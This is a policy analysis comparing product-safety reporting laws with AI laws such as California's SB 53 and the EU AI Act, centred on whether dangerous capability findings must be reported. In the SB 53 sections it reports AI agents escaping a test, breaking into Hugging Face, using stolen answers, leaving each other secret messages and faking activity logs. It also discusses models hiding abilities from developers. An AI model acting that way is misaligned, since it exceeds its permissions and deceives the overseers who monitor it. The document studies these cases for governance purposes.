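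The definitions differ mainly on near misses. If a law required companies to report "incidents", they would have to report the escaped agent under two of these definitions but not under the OECD's. The researcher's discovery would not be an incident under any of the three.

### Latent conditions and software vulnerabilities

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied disasters in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, drew a similar distinction between active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with a system, such as an operator who skips a step, and its effects are usually immediate. A latent condition is a weakness that comes from earlier decisions by designers or managers, such as an alarm that operators can't hear. It can lie dormant for years until it combines with an active failure and causes an accident. Reason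 considered latent conditions especially worth looking for because people can correct them before they contribute to an accident.

Like a latent condition, a dangerous capability comes from earlier design decisions and can lie dormant. But in Reason's account, latent conditions are holes in the defenses between a hazard and its possible victims. The ability to hack is closer to the hazard than to a hole. The hole is the developer's mistaken belief that the model lacks the ability, because that belief may lead it to release the model with weak safeguards. On this view, a finding reveals a latent condition if it exceeds the developer's baseline, but not if it only confirms it. The comparison also understates the danger, because Reason was mostly concerned with mistakes and broken rules, whereas an attacker may be searching for the hole.

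Cybersecurity specialists distinguish a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone could exploit, from an incident, in which someone harms a system or its data or is about to. They can therefore report a vulnerability without claiming that an incident has occurred. For example, the Linux flaw that Heelan found with o3 has an entry in CVE, a catalogue of vulnerabilities, even though he found it before any known attack. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names CVE as an inspiration for that database, but the database's main records are of harmful events.

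A capability resembles a vulnerability in that it can exist before anyone knows about it, several people can discover it independently, and publishing the details can help attackers as well as defenders.

Unlike a vulnerability, which a product's owner would normally want to remove, a dangerous capability may be the reason people use the product. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Removing the model's ability to find flaws would make it less dangerous in a criminal's hands, but those organizations could no longer use it for this purpose.

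A dangerous capability may also have no patch. A software company can correct faulty code, but Wei and Heim point out that AI safety problems are probabilistic and harder to fix within the model. A developer can block dangerous requests or restrict access, but the model still has the capability.

A vulnerability usually lies in the system under threat, so its finder can tell the company responsible, wait for a repair and then publish. A hacking capability lies in the attacker's tool, so telling the developer may reduce access to the tool but doesn't protect the hospitals and water companies that an attacker might target with a copy or a rival model. The finder may need to warn them too. A jailbreak is much more like a vulnerability, because it is a weakness in the developer's own safeguards that the developer can often repair.

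### Choosing a date

Although a capability itself has no date, a capability finding can have several: when the model acquires the ability, when someone finds it, when the developer confirms it, when someone publishes it, and when someone misuses it, if that happens. These dates can be months apart. In the virology case, OpenAI published a score for o1 in December 2024, about four months before the press covered the finding. The entry in the OECD's monitor is dated April 22, 2025, and there is no known case of misuse.

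If a reporting deadline ran from the day the model acquired the ability, it would often expire before anyone knew there was anything to report. That date may also be impossible to establish, because it depends on whether the ability was dormant at release or came later. It is still useful for working out how long people have been exposed to the danger.

The date of discovery is easier to establish, and a deadline that starts then gives an authority the earliest realistic warning. But the finder may be a student who has no legal duty to report and doesn't realize how serious the result is. It is also unclear whether discovery means the first success or the point at which the finder has ruled out leaked answers and human help. If only developers had a duty to report, it could discourage them from testing their released models, since they could avoid having to report a capability by not looking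 for it.

Starting the reporting period when the developer confirms the result would reduce false alarms, and the developer is best placed to compare the result with its records. However, the developer could delay the deadline by taking a long time to confirm. A rule could prevent this by giving the developer a fixed period to investigate after it receives a credible report, then requiring it to report what it knows.

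Publication of the finding has a clear date, but by then attackers can read about the capability too, and a company could avoid reporting by keeping the finding secret. The first misuse is clearly an incident, but waiting for it means losing the chance to prevent it, and the first misuse that investigators detect may not be the first that occurred.

Because a capability is not itself an event, the most workable event to use is someone obtaining credible evidence of it, followed by a short period for checking. In some other industries, reporting duties already begin when a company receives new information about a danger.

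### The case for keeping capabilities out of incident reporting

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would handle capabilities differently. Its members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and the law often requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

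The Forum puts "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, under information sharing. An agreement its members signed in March 2025 lists them as one of three categories, separate from vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. A developer may choose to brief a government about a new capability, but the Forum wants compulsory reports to depend on specific events. It would generally leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels too.

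There is a good practical case for this division. Abilities improve gradually, so any reporting threshold is partly arbitrary. If the threshold is low, an authority could receive so many test results that it misses the important ones, and if it is vague, each company will interpret it differently. Early information is also most useful when people can share it before they are sure. An engineer who suspects that a new scaffold has brought out a dangerous ability could ask another company to try it on its own model that afternoon. If the conversation might start a legal deadline, the company's lawyers would want to review it first, and the engineer might decide not to ask. The division also has some support from the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, where compulsory reporting generally applied to severe harm and voluntary systems were better at collecting information about near misses and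 issues.

The main argument against voluntary sharing is that it is most likely to fail when the information matters most. Sharing a minor finding does a company little harm, but sharing a serious one could delay a product or lead a government to restrict it. Wei and Heim doubt that voluntary reporting would work as well in AI as it has in aviation, partly because competition discourages developers from sharing. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part in a similar program.

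The existing agreement also leaves out many people who would need a warning. At the time of the Frontier Model Forum's paper, only the Forum's six members shared information, although the Forum was exploring ways to include governments and other developers. Neither a hospital nor an outside researcher who finds a capability has access to the exchange. Outsiders also can't judge how well it works. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its paper doesn't describe any of them.

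The Forum's demand for precise triggers is reasonable, but confirmation of a capability can be a precise trigger. OpenAI's framework already defines High and Critical levels, and a developer's confirmation that a released model has reached one of them is a specific event with a date. For a capability that could help someone start an epidemic, waiting for a harmful event would defeat the purpose of reporting.

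The Forum argues convincingly against treating every worrying test result as an incident. That doesn't mean reporting a capability should always be voluntary, because a law can require people to report a condition as well as an event. A government could reserve the word "incident" for events and still require a confidential notice when a developer has credible evidence of a new and severe capability in a released model. If the duty began only at that point, engineers could continue to share suspicions without triggering a legal deadline.

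## How other industries report dangers found in products already on sale

Since 1977, US chemical companies have had to tell the government when they learn that a product may be toxic, even if nobody has fallen ill. US laws on consumer products and vehicles also require some reports before anyone is hurt, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a related duty on makers of software and connected devices. These laws differ in how sure a company must be before it has to report, which matters a good deal for AI.

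### What a company has to know

Anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment". Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act sets this requirement, and the EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days.

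EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) lists cancer, birth defects and death among the substantial risks to health, if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical or a few. A company doesn't have to search for such evidence, but EPA treats the company as knowing whatever a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know, and doesn't accept negligence or deliberate avoidance as an excuse.

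Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act uses almost the same standard of belief but sets a much shorter deadline. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance *How Can My Company Report a Potentially Defective or Hazardous Product*, companies have 24 hours to report once they have information that reasonably supports any of several conclusions, including that the product "contains a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public", creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury, or breaks a safety rule. The duty covers retailers as well as manufacturers, importers and distributors.

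A company that isn't sure whether it must report can investigate first. After 10 working days, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission normally presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found. The commission also says that "the law does not require injury or harm to have occurred."

The reporting period for vehicles starts later. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the regulations of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives a manufacturer five working days to report a defect after the manufacturer or the agency determines that it is related to safety. Information that merely points to a defect doesn't start the period. The manufacturer must eventually supply a chronology of the warranty claims, field reports and other evidence behind its decision, with the date it received each one, which lets the agency see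 how long the company took to decide.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets an even higher threshold for reporting. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product only if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the permission of the system's owner. By then at least one attack has occurred, though most of the product's users may still be unharmed. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, including some that could have compromised important data or functions but did not. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that these duties began on September 11, 2026, and apply to products already on sale.

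According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), a manufacturer becomes aware of the problem once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. The evidence can come from outside the company, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* lists a customer complaint and a media report as examples.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Penalty |
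|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (US) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 calendar days | EPA | Yes, in an online database, except for confidential business information | Civil fines, and criminal penalties for knowing violations |
| Consumer products (US) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion that the product is dangerously defective, creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or breaks a safety rule | 24 hours, after an investigation of normally no more than 10 working days | CPSC | Not on the commission's public product-safety site | Civil fines, and criminal penalties for knowing violations |
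| Vehicles (US) | A determination that a defect is related to safety | 5 working days | NHTSA | Yes, with other recall information | Civil fines |
| Exploited vulnerabilities (EU) | Awareness of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | A national security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Not automatically, though ENISA can list publicly known flaws once a fix exists | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

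Regulators cannot impose the EU penalties until December 11, 2027, when the Act's article on fines takes effect. The reporting duty starts earlier, in September 2026.

### One AI discovery under the four rules

Suppose a university researcher emails an AI company logs showing that its released model, run with a new scaffold, broke into a practice network. The model's system card had said it could not enter that network.

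If AI companies had a duty like the one for consumer products, this company would have about two weeks to investigate and one more day to report. A duty like the one for chemicals would give it 30 days to report, starting when its information reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk. Detailed logs might support that conclusion on the day the company received them, but a vague email would not.

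If the vehicle rule were copied for AI, the company would have no deadline until it or the authority decided that the ability was a safety defect. A copy of the EU duty wouldn't require a report, because the researcher owned the network and no malicious actor was involved. In cases like this, the Cyber Resilience Act allows anyone who finds a vulnerability or a near miss to report it voluntarily.

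The chemical and consumer laws are therefore the better models for capability findings. Requiring a report only after a malicious actor exploits a flaw makes more sense for software, where people find huge numbers of flaws and often fix them before anyone exploits them. An authority that collected every unfixed flaw would also hold a list that spies and criminals would want to steal. Severe capability findings are much rarer, and the developer often can't fix the problem.

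### Almost fifty years of chemical notices

The chemical law has the longest record of the four. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the agency's justification for continuing to collect the notices, counts 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025. From 2022 to 2024, EPA received an average of 552 a year from about 35 companies. It estimates that each notice takes a company around 50 hours to prepare and costs about $5,100. EPA spends roughly seven hours on each notice.

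EPA screens every notice shortly after it arrives to pick out cases that deserve a full assessment of the chemical's risk and to pass others to the right office. It has also used the information to write testing rules, regulations and warnings about particular chemicals. Many companies told EPA they had responded to their own findings by warning workers and customers, changing labels, altering how they made or handled a chemical, or stopping production. EPA lists these kinds of response without counting them, so it is unclear what share of the 25,222 notices led to action.

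Compliance was poor enough in the early years that EPA launched a voluntary audit program in 1991, 14 years after the law took effect. Companies checked their files for information they should have reported, and 123 had settled with the agency by 1996. The settlements are good evidence of under-reporting, but they don't show how many important findings the companies had failed to report.

Over-reporting is harder to measure. EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (2015) says some companies failed to report when they should have, and others reported when they didn't need to, because they misunderstood the phrases "substantial risk" and "actual knowledge". EPA has issued several rounds of guidance since 1977. In 2003, it extended the reporting deadline from 15 days to 30 and revised its explanation of what companies should report. It now accepts that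 the guidance is out of date, and planned to publish a new draft for comment in 2026.

These problems would probably be worse for AI, at least at first. When the chemical law took effect, toxicologists already had well-established tests for cancer and birth defects, but companies still disagreed with EPA about what to report.

EPA also accepts voluntary notices from those with no duty to report, including universities, unions and private citizens. It received an average of five a year from 2022 to 2024, compared with 552 under the compulsory rule. Part of this gap arises because the companies with a legal duty also do most of the testing, and cautious companies may file compulsory notices when voluntary ones would be enough. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, so voluntary reports probably would not have brought in most of the same information. This counts against the Frontier Model Forum's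 preference for keeping the sharing of information about capabilities voluntary, although the Forum's members have an agreement to share information with one another, unlike the people who send EPA voluntary notices.

### When a company doesn't call it a defect

General Motors (GM) is the best-known example of what can go wrong when a reporting deadline starts only once the company itself decides that a product has a safety defect. The ignition switches in some of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew in the mid-2000s that the cars could stall, but the company classified the problem as one of customer convenience rather than safety and did not begin a recall until February 2014. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

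In May 2014, GM agreed to pay a $35 million civil penalty for failing to report the defect on time. This was the maximum allowed then, but it was tiny for a company of GM's size.

NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) requires vehicle manufacturers to submit early-warning information about possible defects, so the agency can look for patterns without waiting for a company to decide that a defect exists. The rule was in effect for most of the years when GM failed to act, but the agency still didn't identify the defect. A regulator needs people who can interpret the information as well as the legal right to receive it.

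An AI developer could easily make GM's mistake. If it had to report only after deciding that a capability crossed one of its own thresholds, it could classify a worrying result as an artifact of an unusual scaffold and keep testing. The "reasonably supports" standard makes this harder, because an authority can later examine what the company knew and ask whether a sensible person would have reached the conclusion sooner.

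### Features an AI law could borrow

Under the chemical law, a company doesn't have to report information if it knows that EPA has already been adequately informed. EPA describes the information it wants as unpublished and not already known to the agency. This exemption depends on what EPA knows, whereas in drug safety, whether a reaction counts as expected depends on what the company wrote in its own reference document.

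If an AI law copied this exception, a developer could not avoid reporting a discovery by claiming to have expected it all along. It would have to show that the authority already knew. A system card that described the risk as "acceptable" wouldn't adequately inform anyone about a particular ability. The authority would still need a baseline, in the form of dated copies of the cards and notices it received, but anything vague or missing in them would count against the developer.

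Staged reports would also suit capability findings, because a finding takes much longer to check than to describe. A car manufacturer's first report needs little more than the manufacturer's name, the vehicles involved, and a description of the defect and the risk. The manufacturer must send the remaining details within five working days of confirming them, and correct some of the earlier ones if they are wrong. An AI developer's first notice could give the model version, the scaffold, the number of attempts and successes, and any human help. Later notices could add a comparison with older models or the result of an independent replication.

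Any form for such notices should have a field for the date the developer first received the evidence. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's new reporting platform won't have a field for the date a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability until a later version, so manufacturers have to rely on their own records to prove that they met the 24-hour deadline.

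Companies may be more willing to report a danger early if reporting isn't treated as an admission of fault. CPSC tells companies that filing a report doesn't necessarily lead to a recall. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, giving notice doesn't by itself increase the notifier's liability. This protection is fairly narrow, because a company can still be liable for the flaw itself, but it removes one reason for lawyers to delay the notice.

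The EU law also covers flaws in components made by other companies. NCSC Ireland advises that if attackers exploit such a flaw, the maker of the final product must report it after confirming that its product is affected. An AI law could place a similar duty on a company that builds an agent around someone else's model. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that organizations supporting open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in its development. The Act exempts these organizations from fines. A similar exemption could make sense for non-profit groups that maintain open-weight models, since a large fine might persuade them to stop.

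None of the four duties would apply to a university laboratory that only tests a product and finds a danger. The laboratory can send a voluntary notice, and telling the manufacturer may start the period in which the manufacturer must report. This division of labor is reasonable for a hosted model whose developer responds to messages. It works badly when the original developer of an open-weight model has closed down or is outside the authority's reach.

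### Where AI models differ from cars and chemicals

A manufacturer reporting a vehicle defect has to estimate the percentage of vehicles that actually contain it and, where applicable, give its physical location. These requirements make little sense for a capability. Every copy of a released model has the same parameters, so the percentage is always 100%, but whether anyone can use the capability depends on the scaffold and the computing budget.

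The chemical law fits dangerous capabilities better because they usually aren't defects, and the law covers risks even when nothing is wrong with the product. Chlorine, for example, disinfects water because it is poisonous to microbes.

Chemical notices also show that a report can be worthwhile without a recall. A car manufacturer that reports a defect has to include a plan to fix it, and a developer that has published a model's weights couldn't honestly write one. A company that discovers a chemical is toxic can't make it harmless either, but it can warn the people who handle it. The closest equivalent for AI is to warn an attacker's likely targets.

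However, a chemical's toxicity is much more stable than a model's capabilities. A sound study from 1985 showing that a chemical causes cancer is still useful today, although people may now use the chemical differently. A notice that a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 5% of attempts could be out of date within months if someone writes a better scaffold. An AI authority would need updates after the first notice, and probably a rule about how large a change justifies an update. If every improvement counted, the developer of a popular model might have to report every week.

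Publishing notices is also more dangerous for AI capabilities than for chemicals. EPA puts notices online because workers and customers need to know what could poison them, and the knowledge rarely helps anyone to cause harm. Attackers might learn from a detailed capability notice which model and scaffold to use. The EU's rules on software flaws are a better guide. The national team that receives a notice normally passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, but in exceptional cases it can delay doing so if sharing would create a security risk. The manufacturer must still tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

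The resources needed to process the notices are harder to predict. EPA can screen a toxicity study in a few hours because the company has already done the experiment and reported it in a familiar format. An AI authority could read a developer's logs just as quickly, but checking them might require access to the model, a copy of the scaffold and millions of tokens for each attempt. A proper trial of biological uplift takes too long to serve as a warning, so the authority would usually have to act on the first notice.

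## What AI laws in force require after a capability is discovered

No AI law now in force contains a duty like the one on US chemical companies, which must report evidence of a danger before it hurts anyone. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three define the term identically. A dangerous capability alone doesn't meet that definition. It isn't an incident under the European Union's AI Act either, but a code of practice linked to the Act can require a developer to tell the regulator about it by means other than an incident report.

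### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
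- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

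None of the four categories covers the university researcher's finding that a new scaffold gets a released model to break into a practice network. The first three require harm, and nobody has suffered any. The finding may be evidence that a catastrophic risk exists, but the risk has not materialized. The fourth doesn't require harm, but the model did what the researcher asked and deceived nobody.

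The answer could change if the researcher also showed that the model deliberately hid its ability during the developer's tests. Hiding it is arguably a deceptive technique against the developer, and a test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit deception. The developer would still have to accept that the model had subverted its controls or monitoring and that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, the reportable event would be the deception, since the same hacking ability displayed openly would not trigger a report.

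This result fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The California Legislature explains in its findings that incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act contains nearly the same sentence. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. A lawyer could cite the findings and this rule to argue for a broader reading, but it is hard to see how a court could ignore the harm requirement in three categories that state it expressly.

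### Deadlines and recipients

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

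New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The sponsor's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will enforce the law and issue rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Under the act, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

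The second starting point makes it harder for a developer to delay as GM did, but the developer must still have reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Even complete logs of a break-in to a practice network wouldn't start the 72 hours, because such a break-in isn't a critical safety incident.

California's reporting duty applies only to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning they do themselves. A laboratory that retrains someone else's open-weight model will almost certainly use far less, so it has no duty to report, even if its version is the dangerous one. SB 53 doesn't settle whether the retrained copy still counts as one of the original developer's models. The open-weight model in the Toronto worm experiment ran on a single chip and may well have been too small for the law to cover. Developers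 may report incidents involving such models voluntarily.

### How SB 53 became narrower

An earlier version of the bill gave capabilities more prominence. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a separate definition of "dangerous capability". It covered a model's capacity to give expert-level help with the same kinds of weapon, to conduct or assist in a cyberattack, to commit certain crimes with limited human intervention, or to evade control. That version defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass harm from an incident involving one of these capabilities.

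The committee also proposed that developers set capability thresholds and disclose when their models exceeded them. The final law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess such thresholds and to summarize the results of their assessments, but it does not expressly require them to announce that a model has crossed one.

Legislators then narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), reports that they merged the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk and limited some incident categories to incidents that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The table compares the categories before and after these changes.

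| Category | Version of July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's parameters | Reportable without harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk that materializes | The same |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Outside a test designed to elicit it | Also has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

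The July version wouldn't have covered the researcher's finding either. It included "dangerous capability" in its definition of catastrophic risk, but would have required developers to report only the harm that resulted. The changes are therefore poor evidence that legislators considered a duty to report capabilities and rejected it. They removed a different early warning, the duty to report the theft of a model's parameters before anyone used them to cause harm.

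Moving the capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk also changed how they were defined. In July, a model only had to assist in a cyberattack, but under the final law it has to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A far more destructive version of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 might not count as a catastrophic risk under the final wording, because people still made the important decisions.

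### How California read the threshold after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, and it was unclear whether the law covered the incident. Writing that month, Arnold and Llerena ruled out the three categories that require harm, then examined each condition of the fourth.

The agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But they might only have used every available means to solve the task, and it isn't clear from the public reports whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had planned to measure hacking skill, not to attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. Nobody had been injured,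 the financial damage was limited, and almost any improvement in a model could be said to increase its potential for harm. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach.

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His office receives the reports, so its reading of the law matters in practice, but it isn't a court ruling. Snow also spoke before METR published its investigation later in August. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which bears directly on whether they deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena had already objected that the law requires developers to report only after they have established such facts, even though the purpose of a report is to produce them.

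If an attack on a real company did not qualify, a demonstration on a practice network almost certainly would not. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by asking for proposals to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include wider incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

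### Indirect ways a capability could reach the state

Several other provisions of SB 53 might bring a capability finding to the state's attention. One requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the report. A system card can serve as this report.

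An outsider's scaffold doesn't require a new report, because it leaves the model unchanged. Retraining by an outsider doesn't either, because the duty applies only to versions the developer deploys. When the developer modifies the model, it decides whether the change is substantial, as described in its published safety framework. A capability discovered in March might therefore not appear in an official document until the developer releases its next model in September, and then only if it affects the assessment of that model.

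The framework may be more useful, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. A promise to retest released models or investigate credible outside findings therefore becomes legally binding. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this provision by accusing OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's minimum as adopting a voluntary safety plan and communicating honestly about it. A developer doesn't break the law by ignoring new findings if it never promised to investigate them. Even after making that promise, it can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

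Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary could include the researcher's finding if the developer uses the same model for its own work and reassesses it. But the summary covers risk from the company's own use, while the researcher's finding is about what outsiders could do. SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment without minimum requirements, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

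Members of the public can submit reports too. The portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use assessments. The researcher would have to file an incident report, which requires the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, but the discovery wouldn't qualify as a critical safety incident. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

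A developer's employees have a better way to report a dangerous capability. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to wait for harm, so a sufficiently dangerous capability could qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees can also report misleading statements and incidents the company failed to disclose. However, the law doesn't require any employee to report. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, and outside researchers were never covered.

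### Whether a developer must correct an outdated system card

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer tested its model properly and wrote that the model couldn't break into a well-defended network, the statement was probably lawful when the developer published it. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the developer to correct the statement after a researcher proves it wrong.

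If the developer merely leaves the card online, the stronger argument seems to be that a dated card describes what the developer believed on that date, and that SB 53 sets explicit deadlines where it requires documents to be updated. The opposing argument is that the developer makes the statement anew every day the card stays on its website, and would struggle to show that this was reasonable once it had seen good evidence against the claim. This argument becomes much stronger if the developer repeats the claim in an advertisement or relies on it in the card for its next model.

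A later success doesn't make the original card false if the card only records failed runs or calls the risk "acceptable". The ban also covers only statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, or about how a large developer follows its framework. It usually wouldn't cover a wrong claim about a model's ability to find someone's home from a photograph.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, in which the state relies on companies to disclose what they know and then checks their claims. That approach would work better if companies had to keep their disclosures accurate. A cautious developer can protect itself by adding a dated correction to the card, but SB 53 doesn't require one.

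### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55(1)(c) requires the developer of such a model to track and document serious incidents. The developer must also report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

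Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's list, since a single injury could be enough. The word "indirectly" also allows for a long chain of causes. But the harm must have happened, so the researcher's finding isn't a serious incident.

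The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. The code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
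| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The scope of the duty is open to dispute. The Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer could argue that the code goes further than the law when a breach causes none of the four listed harms. The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 places the duty on developers of models, who may know little about the systems other companies build with them. The duty may not cover unreleased models, like one of those in the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. However a court settled these disputes, a capability alone would still not count as an incident.

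### When a finding requires a new Model Report

Another part of the code does cover capability findings. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation.

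The code's examples of such grounds closely match capability findings. One is a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when the model runs. Another is any development suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate, which would cover a dormant ability that the developer's tests missed. Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those involving similar models, but the other grounds apply even if none has occurred.

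If the researcher's logs were credible and the developer had relied on the model's inability to enter such networks, the developer would have to update its Model Report. If it had already assumed that the model could enter them and had built its safeguards accordingly, the logs might not require an update. The explanation in the report is therefore the baseline for judging new findings. The developer must also state when that explanation would stop holding, which makes a completely vague explanation harder to defend. The developer is still the first to judge whether a finding is material.

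The signatory must update its report within a "reasonable" time after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update, so a developer could spend weeks reproducing the researcher's result without clearly breaking this rule. Once the update is complete, the signatory has five business days to give the AI Office the new version. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is about to replace the old one.

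Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. This partly solves the problem of developers rewriting their baselines, because the AI Office will have the old and new versions. The public may not see both, since signatories have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

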